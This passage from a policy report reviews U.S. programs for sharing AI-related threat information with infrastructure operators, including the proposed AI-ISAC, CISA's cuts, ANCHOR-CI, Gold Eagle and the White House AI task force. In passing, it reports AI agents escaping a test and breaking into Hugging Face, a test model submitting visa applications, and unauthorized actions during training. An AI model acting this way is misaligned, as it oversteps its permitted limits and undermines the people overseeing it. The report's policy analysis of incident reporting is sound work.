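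The auditors blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's failure to recruit. They surveyed 135 participants, but only ten replied, all private organizations. Those ten found the service useful, but they may not be typical. An earlier audit also criticized missing information about the program's funding, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

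The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The cost per user is lower, because participants can include ISACs that serve many members. Days before the 2015 Act was due to expire in September 2025, CISA still had no approved plan for the service's future, although it said it had no immediate plans to close the service.

Participation fell while the 2015 Act was fully in force, so legal protection was not enough to keep companies involved. An AI-ISAC would also depend on a few contributors, because few companies develop advanced models, but it would need to share different material. Automated Indicator Sharing suits short technical items that security software can act on immediately. A report about a poisoned data set or an agent that escaped from a test needs an explanation and people to discuss it.

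CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 is closer to what an AI-ISAC would need. It explains how partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's program for working with companies and other governments, can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply and what CISA will do with the information. The playbook supports the IT-ISAC's argument that the government could share AI threat information without a new center. But it is voluntary, and in July 2026 Hugging Face still got no warning before OpenAI's agents broke in.

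### Whether DHS should lead

Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice to lead on AI security. It already manages eight infrastructure sectors and has experience with problems that affect several at once. The 2015 Act also gives stronger protection to reports made through DHS, which is another reason to involve the department.

But AI companies have reasons to be wary of the government. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said a narrow jailbreak had triggered it. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman called the government's conduct "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and wrote that trust between the government and AI companies was low.

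This could discourage developers from reporting jailbreaks to a center led by DHS, especially those the 2015 Act may not cover. A company could reasonably fear that its report would lead the government to restrict its model.

DHS might also struggle to keep control of the work. Hayden predicted a turf war over who leads on AI security. CISA has been absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

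A better arrangement would be a nonprofit that AI developers and infrastructure operators govern together. Developers could pay most of the costs so that small utilities could join free, and the center could send reports to DHS when the companies concerned agreed. DHS would contribute intelligence, but the center would not depend on its budget. This would only loosely fit the plan's phrase "led by DHS". The developers paying for the center might also try to suppress embarrassing warnings, so operators would need enough votes on the board to stop them.

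## What the government has done since July 2025

DHS is not known to have opened the AI-ISAC by 6 December 2026, more than sixteen months after the White House proposed it. The last confirmed official update dates from 3 February 2026. No official is known to have said since then that the government dropped the center or merged it with another program, so it is best described as pending. Other federal programs have taken up parts of the work planned for it.

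### The AI-ISAC's last confirmed status

In February, Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, told reporters at a technology industry summit that the plan for the center was in "a pre-decisional memo," meaning that officials had yet to make a decision, according to Nextgov. Cybersecurity Dive described it as a draft implementation memo that several agencies were reviewing. Andersen said officials were considering "a couple of different options" and that he knew of no timeline.

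He also said the most important thing was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. Officials were apparently still discussing how much DHS should lead the center six months after the White House proposed that it be "led by DHS".

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and puts the Treasury in charge, but it doesn't mention the AI-ISAC. That doesn't cancel the AI-ISAC, but it suggests that the White House didn't see the center as a priority when it wanted quick results.

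On 26 November the White House announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to protect infrastructure, including work to modernize federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Operators cannot tell from this broad aim alone whether the AI-ISAC is still coming. For now, a hospital that finds someone has tampered with its AI can report it to its sector's center or to CISA.

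### CISA's reduced capacity

CISA would probably do much of DHS's work on an AI-ISAC, and it has far fewer people than at the start of 2025. By late May 2026 it had lost roughly a third of its workforce through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had left, including key experts in AI security. Nearly all of the agency's senior career officials were forced out, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

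Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more full-time jobs from CISA. Congress decides whether to make the cuts. CISA has also planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, but they would replace only about a third of the people who left and might not know much about AI.

Leadership at CISA and DHS has changed too. By May, Andersen had become CISA's acting director. Sean Plankey, Trump's choice for permanent director, had withdrawn, and Trump had not nominated anyone else. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not filled the job. Markwayne Mullin replaced Kristi Noem as DHS secretary.

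This turnover makes it harder for companies to share information, because they often rely on people they know. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had left companies less sure who at CISA should receive threat intelligence. CISA also did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, when other agencies did, so its analysts would have struggled to judge a report about the model.

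Andersen said at a conference in June that CISA was ready and that its name appeared throughout the order, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The order does mention CISA often, but mostly in a supporting role. Of the four tasks that involve CISA, it leads one, protecting civilian federal systems and helping infrastructure operators get security tools. It shares the task of testing advanced models with the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA). Other agencies lead the work on the clearinghouse and on grants for vulnerability detection.

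More staff would not solve every problem. Some experts told Axios they doubted how well CISA had protected infrastructure even before the cuts. DHS could pay a nonprofit to run the AI-ISAC, and would then need fewer government analysts, but CISA would still need people to supply the center with intelligence and act on its warnings.

### ANCHOR-CI

The government has done more to restore an older channel. Starting in 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let agencies such as CISA and the FBI discuss threats with groups of infrastructure companies. DHS disbanded it in 2025, under Secretary Kristi Noem. The companies felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and other support, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

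The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). DHS set it up through a Federal Register notice due for publication on 1 July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints members from companies, trade associations, state and local governments and other groups. There are four types of council, covering:

- individual critical infrastructure sectors
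- threats that affect several sectors, such as cyberattacks and newly discovered vulnerabilities
- infrastructure industries
- regions

Members will review current threats, discuss possible vulnerabilities and recommend security improvements. In February, Andersen said that CIPAC "never made any explicit focus on cybersecurity" and that its successor could form working groups on specific topics. One likely topic was operational technology, the hardware and software that control industrial processes, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

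A working group on AI would fit this design well, and CISA could form one faster than it could build a new center. The group could bring banks, hospitals and power companies together to discuss poisoned data or the failure of a model they all use. AI developers have no sector of their own, but CISA wants the new framework to include companies that had no clear place in CIPAC.

However, a working group would not replace an alert service, because an operator facing an attack may need a warning within minutes. The "forums" for discussion that DHS describes in the notice would be more useful for agreeing on how to send such warnings than for sending them.

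In February 2026, companies had not heard whether ANCHOR-CI would keep CIPAC's legal protections, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026). The July notice exempts the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires the government's advisory groups to hold open meetings and publish their records. The exemption lets companies talk privately, but it does not by itself protect them from lawsuits over what they disclose. That protection still depends on the 2015 Act, which is due to expire on 11 December.

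ANCHOR-CI's main result so far is the restored framework. A source told CyberScoop that Mullin wanted to repair relations with companies that felt abandoned under Noem. Because key meetings are private, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they improve security.

### Gold Eagle

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline.

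Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software that controls pumps at hundreds of water utilities. Several companies may find the same flaw and report it separately. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate their searches, confirm the flaw is real and decide how urgently it needs fixing. It would then coordinate the repair and help get the patch to the utilities.

Gold Eagle's partners include the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department, along with open-source software groups and infrastructure companies that officials did not name. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that Anthropic was expected to join. The program mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive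 data or how it would work with CISA's existing programs.

By mid-August, CISA and the Treasury had launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps confirm vulnerabilities, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The tool is Gold Eagle's clearest result so far and a sensible place to start, because duplicate reports waste the time of the people who fix the software.

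The White House presented Gold Eagle as a way to use advanced AI to outpace adversaries, according to *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. This would matter most to small utilities, which may not have enough staff to install every patch quickly.

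Companies may also worry about legal risk. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that banks that report vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 Act reduces this risk, but it gives the strongest protection to reports made through DHS. Gold Eagle is led by the Treasury, which also houses a regulator of national banks. Officials could reassure banks by stating whether a report to Gold Eagle counts as a report to DHS.

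#### Vulnerabilities found with AI and threats to AI

Gold Eagle has a different purpose from the AI-ISAC, though the two are easy to confuse. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in any kind of software, including software that has nothing to do with AI. AI is making these flaws much easier to find. Once the software's maker releases a patch, every user can install it.

Threats to AI systems often have no such fix. If an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, the developer may need to find the bad examples and retrain the model. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and blocking one version may not stop the next. Operators need to know which signs to look for and whether to stop using the system in the meantime.

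The two problems sometimes overlap. If Gold Eagle had existed when OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability in JFrog's software, it could have helped coordinate a patch. But other companies also needed to know that AI agents might be breaking out of a test, and a vulnerability clearinghouse is not designed to send that kind of warning.

#### Early access to advanced models

The order also directed officials to design a voluntary system through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The system could give the government useful information about threats. Developers and officials could also choose which partners get early access, to help protect infrastructure. The order doesn't authorize a mandatory licensing system.

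If these tests showed that a model could break into a common type of industrial equipment, operators would benefit from knowing before the model was released. But the testing process is classified, so officials would need a way to turn the results into usable advice for operators such as water companies without revealing secrets. An AI-ISAC could help with this.

### The White House AI task force

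The White House's newest effort focuses more directly on AI developers. On 29 September 2026, it unveiled another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

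On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Defense Department technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Ruberry (2026) reported the choice of Clayton and Ferguson in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

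The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of AI models.

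#### A reporting system for developers

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is responsible for building a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

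This system would fill some of the AI-ISAC's most important gaps by including AI developers and covering every kind of jailbreak. But the warnings would go to the government, so hospitals and utilities would benefit only if officials passed them on.

On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to let infrastructure operators report attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that members did not announce a rule on who must report, what to report or when.

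The task force has since responded to developers' fears as well. It urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. On 23 November, Newsroom America also listed a think tank's account of the task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. If agencies limited regulatory liability, companies would have less reason to hide their failures. Victims could still sue them, because an agency's promise not to punish a company does not bind anyone else.

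Some disclosure already happens without the government. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting unexpected behavior by its models, including unauthorized actions during training. According to Campus Technology, the company may publish a case even if it caused no harm. Public reports help researchers learn from past failures, but operators also need private warnings during an attack.

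On 3 December, the task force's leaders and representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic set deadlines for four main goals of the accord. The companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors and also agreed to deadlines for internal safety controls, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines are the task force's most concrete result so far, but they concern safety inside AI companies more than warnings to infrastructure operators.

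#### CISA's absence

Trump assigned the task force to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies, and civil society groups. CISA already has relationships with those operators, but Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Experts told Geller in November that the task force could struggle without CISA.

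The criticism is fair, even though the task force has other cybersecurity expertise. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is helping Clayton run a working group on the accord, so one of the AI-ISAC's intended partners is involved. But a national policy office cannot easily replace an agency that deals with utilities and hospitals every day. Andersen said in June that CISA would have "a foot in" every part of the government's AI security work, but that was before the task force existed, so it does not answer the criticism.

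### How these efforts compare with the AI-ISAC

AI developers still lack a route for sending warnings to infrastructure operators, which is the largest remaining gap. The task force plans to collect developers' warnings, and ANCHOR-CI connects the government with operators. CISA could link the two efforts if the task force shared what it learned. Gold Eagle already aims to bring developers and operators together, but only to deal with software vulnerabilities.

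The table compares these efforts with the functions that the AI-ISAC might have. The White House has not settled its exact scope.

| Possible AI-ISAC function | ANCHOR-CI | Gold Eagle | White House AI task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass warnings between infrastructure sectors | Cross-sector councils can discuss threats | Helps distribute patches for software flaws | Has discussed how operators should report attacks |
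| Share threats to AI systems, such as poisoned data and jailbreaks | A working group could discuss them | Covers them only where they involve software flaws | Plans to collect developers' reports of jailbreaks and other problems |
| Warn about attacks that use AI | Councils can discuss them | Helps fix flaws that attackers might exploit | Has discussed reporting standards and legal protection |
| Warn about escaped AI agents | A working group could discuss them | Can help fix the flaws the agents use | Plans to give the government early warning |
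| Help AI developers exchange threat information | Developers could join, but have no sector of their own | Covers software vulnerabilities | Is working on national standards for sharing |
| Give operators government intelligence | Brings operators together with intelligence agencies | Shares priorities for fixing flaws | Has announced no regular service for operators |
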